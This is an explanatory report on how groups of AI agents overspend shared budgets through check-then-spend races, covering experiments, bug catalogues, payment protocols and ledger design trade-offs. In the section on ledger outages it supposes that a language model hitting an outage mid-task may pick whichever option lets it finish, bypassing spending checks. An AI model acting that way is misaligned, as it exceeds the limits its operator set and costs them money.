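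Agents can also overspend together without any bad intent, because they often run the same model and respond to the same event, as Mohammadi's fifty procurement agents do after a price alert. Two people with a joint bank account rarely spend the last $200 at the same moment, so the bank can treat an overdraft as unlikely. An operator of AI agents should expect losses near the maximum far more often than a bank would.

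If an agent has a local limit of $20, working faster only makes it reach the limit sooner. But a provider's ten-minute delay sets no maximum in dollars, so the possible loss grows with the agents' speed. A floor limit doesn't help with small charges, since a 5-cent call would pass even a $1 limit every time.

### Smaller limits and stricter checks

An operator can limit the total loss by lowering each agent's local limit. If the operator can accept a loss of $100, five disconnected agents can have $20 each, but fifty can have only $2 each. With such small limits, agents soon have to stop and wait for the ledger, so the method loses much of its advantage in large groups.

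Another way to limit the loss is to limit the number of calls in progress. TokenOps has a policy that queues or rejects calls above a set number. Suppose the program starts a call only while recorded spending is below the limit, and records each charge as soon as the call ends. If at most *n* calls are in progress and each costs at most *c*, the group can exceed the limit by no more than *n* × *c*. With 20 calls at up to 25 cents each, the group can overspend by at most $5, however fast the agents work.

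This is much better than $60, but the program has to keep its own record of costs because the provider's figures may arrive ten minutes late. It also has to update its count of calls in progress atomically, or several agents could take the last place at once. Alternatively, the operator can give each process a fixed number of places in advance.

Agents can also use quick local checks at first and strict ones near the limit. They must switch while the remaining budget on the ledger is at least as large as the spending that may still be unrecorded. If up to $60 of a $500 budget may be unrecorded, the group should switch when the ledger shows $440 spent. It must then wait for the outstanding charges to arrive, because they may already have used the last $60. After that, every purchase needs an atomic reservation. Most calls never have to wait, but the $60 estimate is safe only if something also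 limits the rate of spending.

In the example of the five plane tickets, the agents could have $1,000 of unrecorded purchases on a $500 budget, so the group is near its limit from the start and even the first ticket needs a strict check. The agents could still pay for taxis and model calls under small local limits, if the operator sets aside enough money to cover those limits.

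## How much is overspent when checks are not atomic, and who pays

When agents spend first and record the charge later, the overrun can reach (*N* − 1) × *R* in the worst case, but this formula doesn't predict how much a real program will overspend, or how often. The tests with AI agents mostly put a few cents or less at stake, while older cases from online shops and banks involve much larger sums.

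### Three agents and a budget of 60 units

In the most direct test, Khan ran each of five programs 30 times. In each run, three agents started together, and each made one call to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. A call cost 23 budget units of $0.00001 each, but the programs that estimated the cost in advance allowed 31 units per call.

| Program | Budget | Agents that could make their call | Units spent | Trials overspent |
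|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget without a lock (Python) | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared budget with a lock (Python) | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Shared budget with a lock (Rust) | 60 | 1 | 1 | 0 of 30 |
| Budget split three ways (Rust) | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Budget split three ways (Rust) | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

In the unlocked program, every agent found 60 units remaining, passed the check and called the model. The three calls cost 3 × 23 = 69 units, 9 over the limit. The overspend was 15% of the budget, or about a hundredth of a cent. That percentage is a poor guide to other systems because it depends on the number of agents. Ten agents would all have passed the same check and spent 230 units, almost four times the limit.

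Khan repeated the test with budgets of 50, 69 and 100 units. The unlocked program overspent at 50 but not at 69 or 100, because the three calls together cost exactly 69. The code had the same fault at all three budgets, so a program like this can work correctly for a long time, then overspend when the budget runs low or someone adds a fourth agent.

With a lock, the first agent reserved 31 units and left 29, so the program refused the other two. One of those refusals was false, because two calls at 23 units each would have fit within the 60 units. The locked Rust program spent only 1 unit because Khan gave it a much shorter prompt, so its spending is not comparable with the rest. It still reserved 31 units per call and refused two agents.

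Splitting 60 units gave each agent 20. This was less than the estimate of 31, so no agent made a call. Splitting 100 units gave each agent 33, and all three could go ahead. Neither result is a demanding test of dividing a budget. In the first case nobody spent anything, and in the second even the unlocked program would have stayed within the limit. The case for division rests more on arithmetic than on this experiment. (Khan's split programs also use the affine types described earlier.)

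### Why 30 out of 30 is not a rate

Khan set the model's temperature, which controls how much its answers vary, to zero, so the calls were almost identical from one trial to the next.

The order of events barely changed either. The Python program used asyncio, a library that runs one task at a time and switches to another whenever the current one has to wait. Each agent checked the budget and then waited for the model, so even without unlucky timing, all three had checked before the first answer came back.

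The 30 trials are thus close to a single trial repeated 30 times. A standard significance test treats them as independent, and it puts the odds that chance explains the difference between the locked and unlocked programs at less than one in 10 quadrillion. Khan reports this figure but doesn't rely on it.

The experiment shows that, without a lock, agents that start together will overspend whenever the total cost of their calls exceeds the budget. It can't show what share of real agent groups overspend, because that depends on how often agents check at the same moment and how close they are to the limit when they do. Khan also wrote the unlocked program to reproduce a pattern from bug reports, rather than taking it from a company's live system.

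### Tools that notice the cost too late

Many developers use a ready-made budget control instead of writing their own. Khan compared five such controls on a task that kept a single agent in a loop of retries, using Claude Sonnet 4 and a $0.02 cap. All five overspent in 30 of 30 runs, while Khan's own library, which reserves the estimated cost before each call, never did. The temperature was again zero, so these trials were also nearly identical. With only one agent, there was no race. The tools overspent because they checked the wrong quantity or checked too late.

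Three of the five, the agent-building frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, can stop an agent after a set number of steps or turns, but this limit doesn't account for prices. The other two track cost but check it after each call. They are LiteLLM, a proxy that passes requests on to model providers, and a small LangGraph add-on that Khan wrote in the style of a tool called AgentGuard.

The two kinds behave differently in a second comparison, which had a cap of $0.0054 and ten runs for each combination. The table gives average spending as a share of the cap.

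| Control | What it checks | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Number of steps | 118% | 881% | 606% |
| CrewAI | Number of steps | 80% | 1,395% | No run finished |
| AutoGen | Number of turns | 32% | 908% | 172% |
| AgentGuard-style add-on | Cost after each call | 116% | 168% | 113% |
| LiteLLM proxy | Cost after each call | 105% | 168% | 113% |
| Khan's library | Estimated cost before each call | 12% | 0% | 34% |

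Under the same CrewAI setting, spending reached 80% of the cap with one model and almost 14 times the cap with another. A step limit can stop an endless loop, but it doesn't limit spending. The two cost checks stayed much closer to the cap because they let through only the one call that crossed it. With several agents, they would let through every call already in progress, so the check-then-spend race would return.

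Khan's library stayed under the cap partly by letting agents do less work. The 0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 means that the library refused the first call, so the agent did no work. The table compares spending, not usefulness. A four-line Python counter that used the same estimates also kept a single agent within its cap in all 30 runs, so the result does not depend on Rust.

Overspending also depends on the task. In another set of runs, Khan allowed up to eight steps and set no cost limit. GPT-4o mini spent 9% of the $0.0054 and Claude Haiku 4.5 spent 66%, so agents without cost controls don't always overspend, even on a task that encourages it.

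A check before each call, even an atomic one, also fails if the ledger's record of past charges is too low. Khan simulated a provider that under-reports usage, running 1,000 sessions for each case with a $0.02 cap. With truthful reports, no session overspent. When the provider reported half the true cost, 666 sessions overspent, and when it reported a fifth, all 1,000 did, by an average of 138% of the cap. Comparing the ledger with the actual bill after every third call reduced this to 593 sessions and an average of 23%.

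### An allowance that protected the buyer but not the seller

In Khan's tests, the agents' operator pays for any overspending. Ling and colleagues studied x402, a system for software to pay for web services, in which the seller can lose money instead. A server responds to a request with a price, and the buyer's program sends the request again with a signed authorization to pay. If the final price is unknown, as with model calls, the buyer can sign an allowance, a maximum amount. The seller does the work and then collects the actual cost from the allowance. A blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together, carries out the transfer.

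Before starting work, the seller checks that the allowance still contains a small minimum, but doesn't reserve any of it. In the test, the allowance was 10,000 units, or one cent, and 50 requests for AI-generated text arrived at the same time.

| | Requests | Value in units |
|---|---|---|
| Allowance | | 10,000 |
| Served | 50 | 47,277 |
| Paid for | 4 | 1,057 |
| Served but not paid for | 46 | 46,220 |

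All 50 requests passed the check, and the seller answered all of them. Only four payments went through, which left 97.76% of the delivered value unpaid.

The buyer's cap held throughout because the blockchain blocks any transfer that would exceed the allowance. That final check is atomic, but it happens after the seller has delivered, so the seller can go unpaid.

The race accounts for most of the loss, but perhaps not all. Even if the seller had collected the whole allowance, 79% of the value would have been unpaid. But it collected only about a tenth of the allowance, and since the average request cost about 950 units, several more payments should have fit within it. Ling and colleagues attribute all 46 failures to overdrawing the allowance. They separately found that a cap on how fast a service settles payments can leave sellers unpaid, and something similar may have contributed here.

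The arrangement is also rare. In a register of services that accept x402, Ling and colleagues found 39 that use allowances, less than 1% of the total after removing duplicates. These came from eight sellers, and the researchers could confirm that 16 were active. They reported their findings to the companies concerned.

They also tested a version of x402 with fixed prices, where one authorization should pay for one delivery. In each of 50 rounds, they sent 20 simultaneous requests with the same authorization to a seller they ran themselves. The seller delivered twice for one payment in 6% of the rounds. Unlike Khan's result, this one depended on timing that varied from round to round, which is a good reason not to apply one system's failure rate to another.

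Their general rule is that a seller should start costly work only once the payment is confirmed or the money is locked. For an allowance, the seller could keep its own ledger and reserve each request's maximum price. If that maximum were 2,000 units, a 10,000-unit allowance would cover five requests at a time, and the others would have to wait. The seller would still lose if the buyer moved the money elsewhere before settlement, so full protection requires a lock on the money itself.

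### Online shops and casino kiosks before AI agents

The same kind of fault cost people money long before AI agents could spend money. Warszawski and Bailis's 2017 study found 22 flaws across 11 of the 12 online-shop programs it examined. Nine could corrupt stock counts, eight let customers spend a gift card or voucher more than once, and five let them receive goods they hadn't paid for.

Warszawski and Bailis tested copies of the programs on their own computers rather than live shops, so they can't tell how many of the roughly two million sites using these programs were vulnerable in practice, or how much any shop lost. For eight of the flaws, they added a 200-millisecond delay between the program and its database, which made the flaw easier to trigger by hand.

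Such faults usually go unnoticed because most shops have little traffic, and even a few sales a second is a lot for them. But the faults can occur without an attacker. A user of Magento, one of the programs, whose site ran 18 copies of the shop's front end, reported a stock count of −14 after putting a product on sale.

Developers disagreed about whether the flaws mattered. Warszawski and Bailis reported 18 of them, and developers had confirmed seven before publication. The developers of Broadleaf, another of the programs, preferred to let customers use the same voucher at the same time because they thought a failed checkout would be a worse experience. The same reasoning supports recording spending afterwards and having the shop pay for any excess. Warszawski and Bailis were unsure whether the developers had considered deliberate abuse.

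The most costly case Warszawski and Bailis describe is Flexcoin, a Bitcoin exchange. In March 2014, an attacker used thousands of simultaneous transfers to overdraw accounts before the exchange updated their balances. Warszawski and Bailis report that the attacker took all the bitcoins stored there, the customers lost their deposits, and the exchange shut down.

A US prosecution involved a problem similar to the race. In *14 Charged in Million Dollar “Gone in 60 Seconds” Bank Fraud* (2012), the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of California announced charges over the theft of more than $1 million from Citibank. The defendants had used cash-advance kiosks at casinos in California and Nevada to withdraw several times their account balances within 60 seconds.

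According to court documents quoted in SC Magazine's *Feds charge 14 with making ATM cashouts appear like one*, the cause was that Citibank's system treated "identical, near-simultaneous withdrawals" as duplicates of a single withdrawal. The system therefore left out real charges altogether rather than recording them late. The bank later said it had closed the flaw.

A budget ledger for agents can make the same mistake. If two travel agents each buy a $200 ticket in the same second, a ledger that identifies duplicates by amount and time will count only one purchase. Giving each purchase a unique key, as Cycles does, prevents this.

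Citibank bore the loss at first. *Ringleader Pleads Guilty To Million Dollar Bank Fraud*, a later release from the same prosecutors, reports that 13 of the 14 defendants had pleaded guilty and the other was a fugitive. The ringleader admitted that the thefts ran from June 2009 to January 2010. According to *Ringleader Sentenced For Million Dollar Bank Fraud*, the group overdrew more than 20 accounts, in one case withdrawing ten times the deposit. The judge sentenced the ringleader to 57 months in prison and ordered him to repay $1,045,585, though the amount the bank recovered may differ.

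### Who bears the loss

Who pays depends largely on what has already happened when a reliable check finally takes place.

| Order of events | Who bears the loss | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Check, then delivery and payment | Nobody, because a refused purchase never starts | A ledger that reserves money first |
| Delivery, then a check that blocks payment | The seller | The x402 allowance |
| Delivery and payment, with no check that blocks either | The owner of the account | Five tickets on a company card |

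In the travel example, the company has to pay for all five tickets. If the card itself had a $500 limit, the card issuer would decline the third ticket before the airline issued it, and neither the company nor the airline would lose money. A hotel that charges a card after the guest's stay risks having the charge declined, but it can still bill the company. A service that sells answers for a tenth of a cent each, like the one in the x402 test, is unlikely to collect what it is owed.

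Who pays also affects who has a reason to fix the fault. An operator that pays for its own agents' overspending usually also controls the ledger, so it can add a lock and keep the savings. An x402 buyer gains nothing from a fix because its cap already works, so the seller or the protocol's developers have to act. Flexcoin's customers were in the worst position because they bore the loss but could neither see nor change the code that caused it.

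### How common the fault is among AI agents

The best available evidence is a catalogue that Khan compiled from public bug reports on GitHub. It has 110 entries from 21 agent projects, dated from 2023 to April 2026. Khan counts 63 as confirmed incidents, in which a user reported an actual overrun. The other 47 are 28 gaps that a project's developers acknowledged, 14 requests for budget features and 5 borderline cases.

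Most of the entries have nothing to do with agents spending at the same time. Khan sorts all 110 by cause:

| Cause | Entries |
|---|---|
| Repeated retries | 27 |
| Costs that users could not see | 22 |
| Prompts that kept growing | 13 |
| Stored data that kept growing | 13 |
| No working budget feature | 12 |
| Delegation to parallel agents | 11 |
| Provider settings that the software ignored | 6 |
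| Images and other media that inflated the cost | 6 |

The 11 entries on parallel delegation come from six frameworks, so the problem isn't confined to one. They make up a tenth of all entries in the catalogue, including feature requests. Khan doesn't say how many of the 11 are among the 63 confirmed incidents.

The sorting is also uncertain. A second person classified the entries independently, and Khan measured how well the two classifications agreed using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For the causes, kappa was only 0.44. One difficulty was telling a single agent's retries from delegation to several agents, which affects how many entries count as parallel delegation.

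Agreement was much higher, at 0.837, on whether an entry was a fixed bug, an unfixed bug, a developer's comment or a feature request. But the count of 63 is based on different categories, so this agreement supports it only indirectly.

The way Khan selected cases is a bigger problem. Khan chose popular projects that either offered a budget setting or had a bug report about excessive cost, then searched them for words such as "budget" and "runaway". Such a search will find overruns where they exist, but it can't show how many agent systems never have one. The catalogue also leaves out closed commercial products and incidents that companies didn't disclose. Khan therefore makes no claim about how common overruns are.

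As a partial check, Khan chose 20 popular agent projects without regard to budget problems, collected 3,461 of their bug reports, and read 186 of them. Khan found possible overruns or missing budget features in 12 of the 20 projects. Only one person classified the reports, often from the title and first comment. The result suggests the problem is widespread among projects, but a project with one such report may have thousands of users who never overspent.

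The reported losses are mostly modest. The largest was about $2,150 for a single user, and another user lost $235 in four days. Khan found no case in which someone stopped an overrun before any user had paid for it, as expected, since people rarely file bug reports about losses that were avoided.

The studies show that the fault recurs in software written by different people for different purposes, and that a lock or a reservation prevents it. They don't show how many groups of agents overspend in normal use, or how much this costs their operators in a year. Measuring either would take billing records from many deployments, including those where nothing went wrong.

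Operators can test their own system for the fault by starting several agents at once, with a budget that covers all but one of them, and checking whether the group overspends. The test can be cheap, as one of Khan's trials cost less than a tenth of a cent. An overrun proves that the fault exists, but a clean result doesn't rule it out, since Warszawski and Bailis had to slow down the database to trigger some of the shop flaws. Adding a delay between the check and the charge makes the test more likely to find the problem.

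## What coordination costs in delay and refused service

Every atomic check makes an agent wait for the ledger, and if the ledger doesn't answer, the agent may have to give up a purchase the budget could have covered. Better engineering can shorten the wait and make lost contact rarer, but no design can prevent every such refusal.

### One ticket left and two disconnected offices

Suppose exactly $200 remains in the travel budget, London and Singapore may both spend it, and the link between them has failed. Zhu and Wang prove that no program can guarantee both that an office will always approve an affordable ticket by itself and that the two offices will never buy two. Their proof compares three situations:

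1. Only London gets a request. The money is there, so London has to approve.
2. Only Singapore gets a request, and it has to approve for the same reason.
3. Both get a request. London has exactly the same information as when it was alone, so it approves. So does Singapore, and together they spend $400.

More reliable equipment would not help, because no machine has crashed and both offices' records are intact. Approving requests at random would not help either. If each office approved a request with probability *p*, both would approve with probability *p*² when both had a request. Setting *p* to 0.1 cuts the risk of a double purchase to 1%, but an office with the only request would refuse it 90% of the time.

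That leaves three rules for the last $200:

| Rule | Only London asks | Only Singapore asks | Both ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| The money belongs to London | London buys | Singapore refuses | London buys, Singapore refuses |
| Neither office may buy without contact | London refuses | Singapore refuses | Both refuse |
| Either office may buy | London buys | Singapore buys | Both buy and overspend by $200 |

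A central ledger in London has the same effect as the first rule, because London's agents can still reach it during the failure and Singapore's can't.

The argument is a special case of the CAP theorem, which applies to any data stored in several places. The letters stand for consistency (every copy answers as if there were only one up-to-date record), availability (every request to a working copy gets a proper answer) and partition tolerance (the guarantees hold during a network failure between copies). A system can't guarantee both consistency and availability during a partition, and even when the network works, guaranteeing both requires the copies to exchange messages and wait for replies.

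Dividing the budget in advance doesn't contradict the theorem, because a disconnected office can still check whether its own share covers a ticket. It can't check how much the whole company has left.

### Why a shared account requires agreement

Even with a working network, several spenders need a way to decide whose purchase comes first. In *The Consensus Number of a Cryptocurrency*, Guerraoui, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2019) measure how hard this is by comparing it with consensus. In a consensus problem, several processes (running programs) each propose a value, and they must all agree on one of the proposals even if some processes crash. An object's consensus number is the largest number of processes that can always reach consensus using objects of that kind and ordinary shared memory.

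An account with one owner has consensus number 1, which means that it requires no agreement. The owner alone decides the order of withdrawals. The owner may not yet know about some incoming payments, but this can only make it underestimate the balance, which doesn't cause overspending.

An account from which *k* processes can withdraw has consensus number *k*. To show that it is at least *k*, Guerraoui and colleagues use the account to hold a vote. They number the processes from 1 to *k* and put 2*k* in the account. Process *p* then does three things:

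1. It writes its proposal where the others can read it.
2. It tries to withdraw 2*k* − *p*.
3. It reads the remaining balance and adopts the proposal of the process with that number.

With five agents, the account holds $10, and the agents try to withdraw $9, $8, $7, $6 and $5. Only one withdrawal can succeed, because even the two smallest add up to $11. If agent 3 withdraws its $7, the balance is $3, and every agent that reads it adopts agent 3's proposal. With *k* agents, the account holds 2*k* dollars and the two smallest withdrawals add up to *k* + (*k* + 1) = 2*k* + 1, so only one can succeed for any *k*.

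A system that lets five agents draw safely on one account can therefore also make five agents agree on anything, so building it is at least as hard as solving consensus. It is also no harder, because Guerraoui and colleagues build a shared account out of consensus objects for *k* processes. No deterministic method can guarantee that participants reach consensus if messages can take arbitrarily long and even one participant may fail.

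A ledger on a single machine avoids these problems because it handles requests one after another. But if that machine stops, all spending stops. If a company copies the ledger to several machines to survive a crash, the copies have to agree on the order of debits.

The result also shows that only the spenders of a particular account need to agree, so 50 teams with separate budgets need 50 small agreements instead of one large one, and a failure in one team doesn't stop the others. Spending from a private share needs no agreement. In a preliminary test with up to 100 processes, a system for single-owner accounts that avoided consensus handled 1.5 to 6 times as many transfers as one that used it, and reduced the delay by up to half.

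### Purchases that fit together need no agreement

Agents that share a budget don't have to coordinate every purchase, because the order matters only when the purchases in progress add up to more than the balance. If two agents each spend $200 of a $500 budget, $100 remains whichever goes first.

*CryptoConcurrency* (Tonkikh and Kuznetsov, 2022) builds a payment protocol on this observation. The protocol stores copies of the accounts on several machines and works as long as fewer than a third of the machines are faulty or malicious. When an account's balance covers all the debits in progress, the protocol approves them without consensus. When it doesn't, the account's owners have to agree on which debits to accept, by any method they like, such as a phone call.

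Checking purchases in pairs isn't enough, as the travel budget shows. Any two $200 tickets fit into $500, but three don't. Tonkikh and Kuznetsov give an example of this kind with four copies, one of them malicious, where a debit needs approval from three:

| Copy | Ticket A | Ticket B | Ticket C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approved | Approval not given | Approved |
| 2 | Approved | Approved | Approval not given |
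| 3 (malicious) | Approved | Approved | Approved |
| 4 | Approval not given | Approved | Approved |

Every ticket has three approvals and the total is $600, even though no honest copy has approved more than $400. To prevent this, the buyer's program compares the lists of purchases that the copies return. If the lists differ, it adds any purchases it was missing and queries the copies again, until enough of them return the same list.

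These repeated requests determine the delay, which the paper measures in round trips (the time for a message to go out and the reply to come back).

| Debits on the account | Worst-case delay |
|---|---|
| One at a time | 5 round trips |
| *k* at once, and all fit | *k* + 4 round trips |
| Several at once that exceed the balance | However long the owners take to agree |

Two of the five round trips fetch the current state of the account. Of the other three, one checks for overspending, one makes sure an approved debit will survive a later dispute, and one publishes the debit. Only the overspending check repeats, up to *k* times.

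If a round trip takes 100 milliseconds, a single debit in CryptoConcurrency takes half a second, and 20 simultaneous debits can take up to 2.4 seconds each. A company's own ledger could respond in one round trip, or 0.1 seconds, plus any time in the queue. CryptoConcurrency is therefore a poor choice for a company that trusts its own ledger, but makes more sense for parties that have no ledger they all trust. Some simpler protocols need only two round trips for a single debit, but they don't support simultaneous debits, and issuing them by accident can permanently block the account.

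With any ledger, the order of purchases matters only when the pending ones could together exceed the balance. The 20 model calls in the earlier example cost at most 25 cents each, or $5 in total, so on a $500 budget their order doesn't matter until less than 1% remains. Five $200 tickets would together exceed the same budget, so their order matters from the start.

### Stingray's allowances for each validator

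Stingray, a payment system described by Sridhar, Sonnino and Kokoris-Kogias (2025), in *Stingray*, avoids most of the repeated requests. It gives each validator, a machine that approves payments, an allowance for how much it may approve before the account owner sends an update. If up to *f* of the 3*f* + 1 validators may be malicious, a payment needs 2*f* + 1 approvals, and each validator may approve up to

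(*f* + 1) ÷ (2*f* + 1)

of the balance. This is two thirds with four validators and approaches one half as the number grows.

In the paper's example, an account with a balance of 9 makes payments of 1, and one of the four validators may be malicious. Each validator may approve 6 payments. At worst, the malicious one approves everything, so each payment needs only two of the three honest validators. Those three can give 3 × 6 = 18 approvals in total, enough for 9 payments, which add up to exactly the balance.

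After 6 payments, the owner sends the validators a list of them, and the validators reset their allowances to two thirds of the remaining 3 units. Two more payments go through, and the owner spends the last unit in a separate step. Because each update covers a fixed fraction of what is left, even a large balance needs few updates.

Sridhar and colleagues compared Stingray with Sui, a blockchain that processes payments from the same account one after another. They used 10 and 50 validators in different parts of the world, with message round trips of 50 to 250 milliseconds between them.

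| Payments from one account | Sui | Stingray |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400–500 ms | Under 500 ms |
| 10 | 4–5 s | Under 500 ms |
| 100 | About 50 s | Under 500 ms |

Stingray is no faster for a single payment. Its advantage comes from processing payments in parallel, and the test suited it well because each payment was much smaller than the balance. Those conditions are closer to agents paying for many model calls than to agents buying a few plane tickets.

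Stingray could refuse all five agents' requests even though the travel budget could pay for two tickets. Each of four validators may approve two thirds of the $500, or $333, which covers one ticket, and a ticket needs three approvals. If the requests reach the validators in different orders, two validators might approve the first agent's ticket, while one approves the second agent's and one approves the third's. No ticket then has three approvals, so no agent can buy one.

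Sridhar and colleagues acknowledge that an account with several owners can lock up this way. The owners can send a request that restores the validators' allowances, then try again, spending less in total. If their requests keep conflicting, they need FastUnlock, a consensus procedure that should free the account within seconds. On Sui, conflicting requests can lock an account for up to 24 hours.

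### How long a check takes beside a model call

Balegas and colleagues measured how distance affects delay by running databases in three Amazon regions, in the eastern US, the western US and Europe, with round trips of 80 to 163 milliseconds between them. In one setup, every client had to consult a strongly consistent counter in the eastern US. Clients there got fast answers, but clients in the other two regions had to wait for messages to cross the network. With a Bounded Counter, every client used the rights held in its own region. This took about 2 milliseconds longer than using a counter that didn't enforce a limit.

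Apart from the few operations that had to wait for a transfer, responses stayed fast even after all the rights were gone. By then, each region's own records indicated that the others probably had none left, so it didn't request a transfer.

Contention was a bigger problem than distance. The strongly consistent counter used a form of compare-and-set, so simultaneous writes collided. About 50% of operations failed with 100 clients, and 90% with 200. The counter started at one billion, so none of these failures happened because the counter had run out. A budget program that treated a failed write as "no money left" would wrongly refuse spending at the same rate. Balegas and colleagues avoided most of these failures by sending each region's operations on a counter through a single process.

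The measurements below come from different systems, so they show the scale of the delays and don't rank the methods.

| Operation | Setup | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Request to Zhu and Wang's prototype | Processes on one machine | Medians of 9.7–12.0 ms |
| Commit in Amazon's Aurora DSQL database | One region | 99% within 7.4 ms |
| Commit in Aurora DSQL | Two regions | 99% within about 30 ms |
| Message and reply in the test by Balegas and colleagues | Between distant regions | 80–163 ms |
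| Payment on Stingray | 10 or 50 validators worldwide | Under 500 ms |

The prototype's times include starting a program, and Zhu and Wang present them only as a check that the system works.

To see whether such delays matter, we can assume that a model call takes 5 seconds and a card approval takes 2. These are round numbers for illustration, not measurements.

| Wait for the ledger | Added to a 5-second model call | Added to a 2-second card approval |
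|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 160 ms | 3.2% | 8% |
| 800 ms (five round trips of 160 ms) | 16% | 40% |

An agent has to wait for the ledger to reserve part of the budget before it starts work, but it can usually continue while the ledger settles the actual charge. Even a ledger on another continent therefore adds little delay relative to the length of most model calls, and proportionally less to a whole turn of an agent like Claude Code. The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds in Anthropic's data.

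The budget check adds proportionally more delay to short, cheap operations. If a paid database lookup takes 200 milliseconds, a 160-millisecond check nearly doubles the time, and an agent making 1,000 lookups in a row waits a total of 160 seconds for the ledger. To avoid a check before every lookup, the agent can reserve enough budget for many lookups at once or use a private share.

### When the ledger does not answer

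If an agent can't reach the ledger, its operator can refuse the purchase (failing closed) or allow it without a check (failing open). The operator has to choose the rule beforehand and put it in the service that holds the payment credentials, because a language model that encounters the outage in the middle of a task may take whichever option lets it finish.

The program also needs a time limit for a slow ledger, because the agent can't tell whether its request was lost, the ledger has stopped, or an answer is still on the way. With a limit of 2 seconds, TigerBeetle would have counted as unreachable during the long slowdown in Kingsbury's test, even though the database was running. Operators should count late answers when they estimate how often their ledger is unavailable.

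When a request misses its deadline, the ledger may still have accepted it, so the agent should retry with the same key, as in Cycles.

Failing open is especially risky when the agents have overloaded the ledger. Suppose a fault makes a group of agents repeat their purchases in a loop. The extra requests slow the ledger past the time limit, so the service stops checking the budget just when the agents are spending fastest. An operator who wants to fail open should therefore set a local spending limit, as card issuers do for offline purchases.

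### What an outage costs under each rule

Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 purchases a day at $20 each, spread evenly, and the ledger is unavailable 0.1% of the time. On average, 10 purchases a day then fall within an outage. Assume that a purchase brings a net benefit of $2 if the budget can cover it and a net loss of $20 if it can't, and let *q* be the chance that it can't. Compared with a ledger that always works, the average daily costs are:

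- refusing: 10 × (1 − *q*) × $2
- allowing: 10 × *q* × $20

| Chance that the budget can't cover a purchase | Daily cost of refusing | Daily cost of allowing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $19.80 | $2.00 |
| 5% | $19.00 | $10.00 |
| 9.1% | $18.18 | $18.18 |
| 20% | $16.00 | $40.00 |

With these numbers, the company should allow purchases when it has plenty of money left and refuse them when it is close to the limit. The payment service can use the last balance it read to estimate which case applies.

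These averages don't show how long each outage lasts. An unavailability of 0.1% could mean 86 seconds every day or a single outage of almost nine hours a year. In 86 seconds, the agents make 10 purchases for $200, and the last known balance is still a good guide. In nine hours, they make about 3,650 purchases for $73,000. If the budget had run out just before the outage, allowing them all would lose $73,000. Refusing them all would cost at most $7,300 in missed benefits, even if the budget could have covered every one.

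If a fault also made the agents buy ten times as fast, the possible loss from allowing unchecked purchases would rise to $730,000. The company could instead allow up to $1,000 of them per outage and refuse the rest. That covers five times the spending in a typical 86-second outage and caps the loss in a long one.

The same calculation gives the value of a more reliable ledger. At a 5% chance, the cheaper rule costs $10 a day, so reducing the ledger's unavailability from 0.1% to 0.01% would save $9 a day, or about $3,300 a year. A backup ledger that costs more than that needs another justification, such as protection against losing records.

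Normal delays are cheap by comparison. If each of the 10,000 purchases waits 160 milliseconds for the ledger, the agents together wait about 27 minutes a day. At an assumed $1 an hour to keep an agent's program running, this waiting costs less than 50 cents a day.

The comparison leaves out what happens after a refusal. The agent may call the model several more times to look for another way to finish the task, and those calls cost money. A refusal could also waste money the company has already spent, such as on a hotel booking that is useless without the flight.

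### Measurements that are still missing

None of these tests used AI agents doing real work. Zhu and Wang used scripted events and say their results don't cover Internet-scale delays, database failover between regions or how often failures happen in production. In the first experiments by Balegas and colleagues, each client waited 100 milliseconds between operations. Sridhar and colleagues sent payments at a fixed rate. Agents that start together or respond to the same price alert probably send their requests in bursts, which would make collisions more common than in these tests.

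To compare the methods properly, researchers would need to know how many purchases a typical group of agents has in progress at once and how often those purchases total more than the remaining budget. They would also need to know what share of refusals are false, how long real ledger outages last, and what agents do when a ledger refuses a purchase.

Operators could collect much of this from their own systems. For each request, the ledger can record the amount, the waiting time, the remaining budget and the decision. Once all the charges have settled, the operator can count how many refused purchases the budget could have covered. Few operators can currently estimate *q*, and without an estimate they can only guess whether to allow or refuse purchases during an outage.

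## How much to reserve when the final cost is unknown

Some false refusals happen because agents reserve more than they spend, even when the ledger is fast and reachable. Smaller reservations reduce these refusals, but the group can overspend if a final charge exceeds its reservation.

Suppose the five travel agents all request budget reservations at once, before they know that each ticket will cost $150.

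| Reserved per ticket | Agents admitted | Total charge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 5 | $750 | $250 over the limit |
| $150 | 3 | $450 | As many tickets as the budget covers |
| $240 | 2 | $300 | One false refusal, $200 left over |

If the remaining budget is *R* and each purchase reserves *h*, at most *R* ÷ *h* purchases, rounded down, can proceed at the same time. For example, a remaining budget of $500 and reservations of $240 allow two.

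Waiting doesn't help the third agent. Once the first two tickets settle, $200 remains, which would pay for another $150 ticket but not for another $240 reservation. If every purchase costs *a*, the total number a limit *L* can admit, even one at a time, is

(*L* − *h*) ÷ *a*, rounded down, plus 1.

For the tickets, $260 ÷ $150 rounds down to 1, and adding 1 gives 2. The money left at the end is always less than one reservation, so this loss is small when each purchase is small compared with the budget.

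An agent can often find out a fare before it reserves anything, but not the price of a model call.

### Three ways to estimate a model call

Khan's library reserves the estimated price of the input plus the price of the longest answer the request permits. By default, it estimates the number of input tokens from the input's length in bytes, which tends to overstate the count because a token usually covers several characters. For Anthropic's models, the library doubles the input estimate because, in the worst case Khan found, a request with nested tool descriptions contained 1.88 times as many tokens as estimated.

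Khan compared this static method with an adaptive version and with counting the tokens directly. The last column below shows how many 5-cent calls could start together on a $5 budget if every call had the ratio shown. With perfect estimates, 100 calls could start together.

| Method | Reservation ÷ actual cost | Added delay per call | Calls at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static estimate | Mean 6.20, median 2.51 | Negligible | 16 at the mean, 39 at the median |
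| Adaptive estimate | Median 2.11 | Negligible | 47 |
| Direct token count | About 1.0–1.1 | 939–1,749 ms on average | 90–100 |

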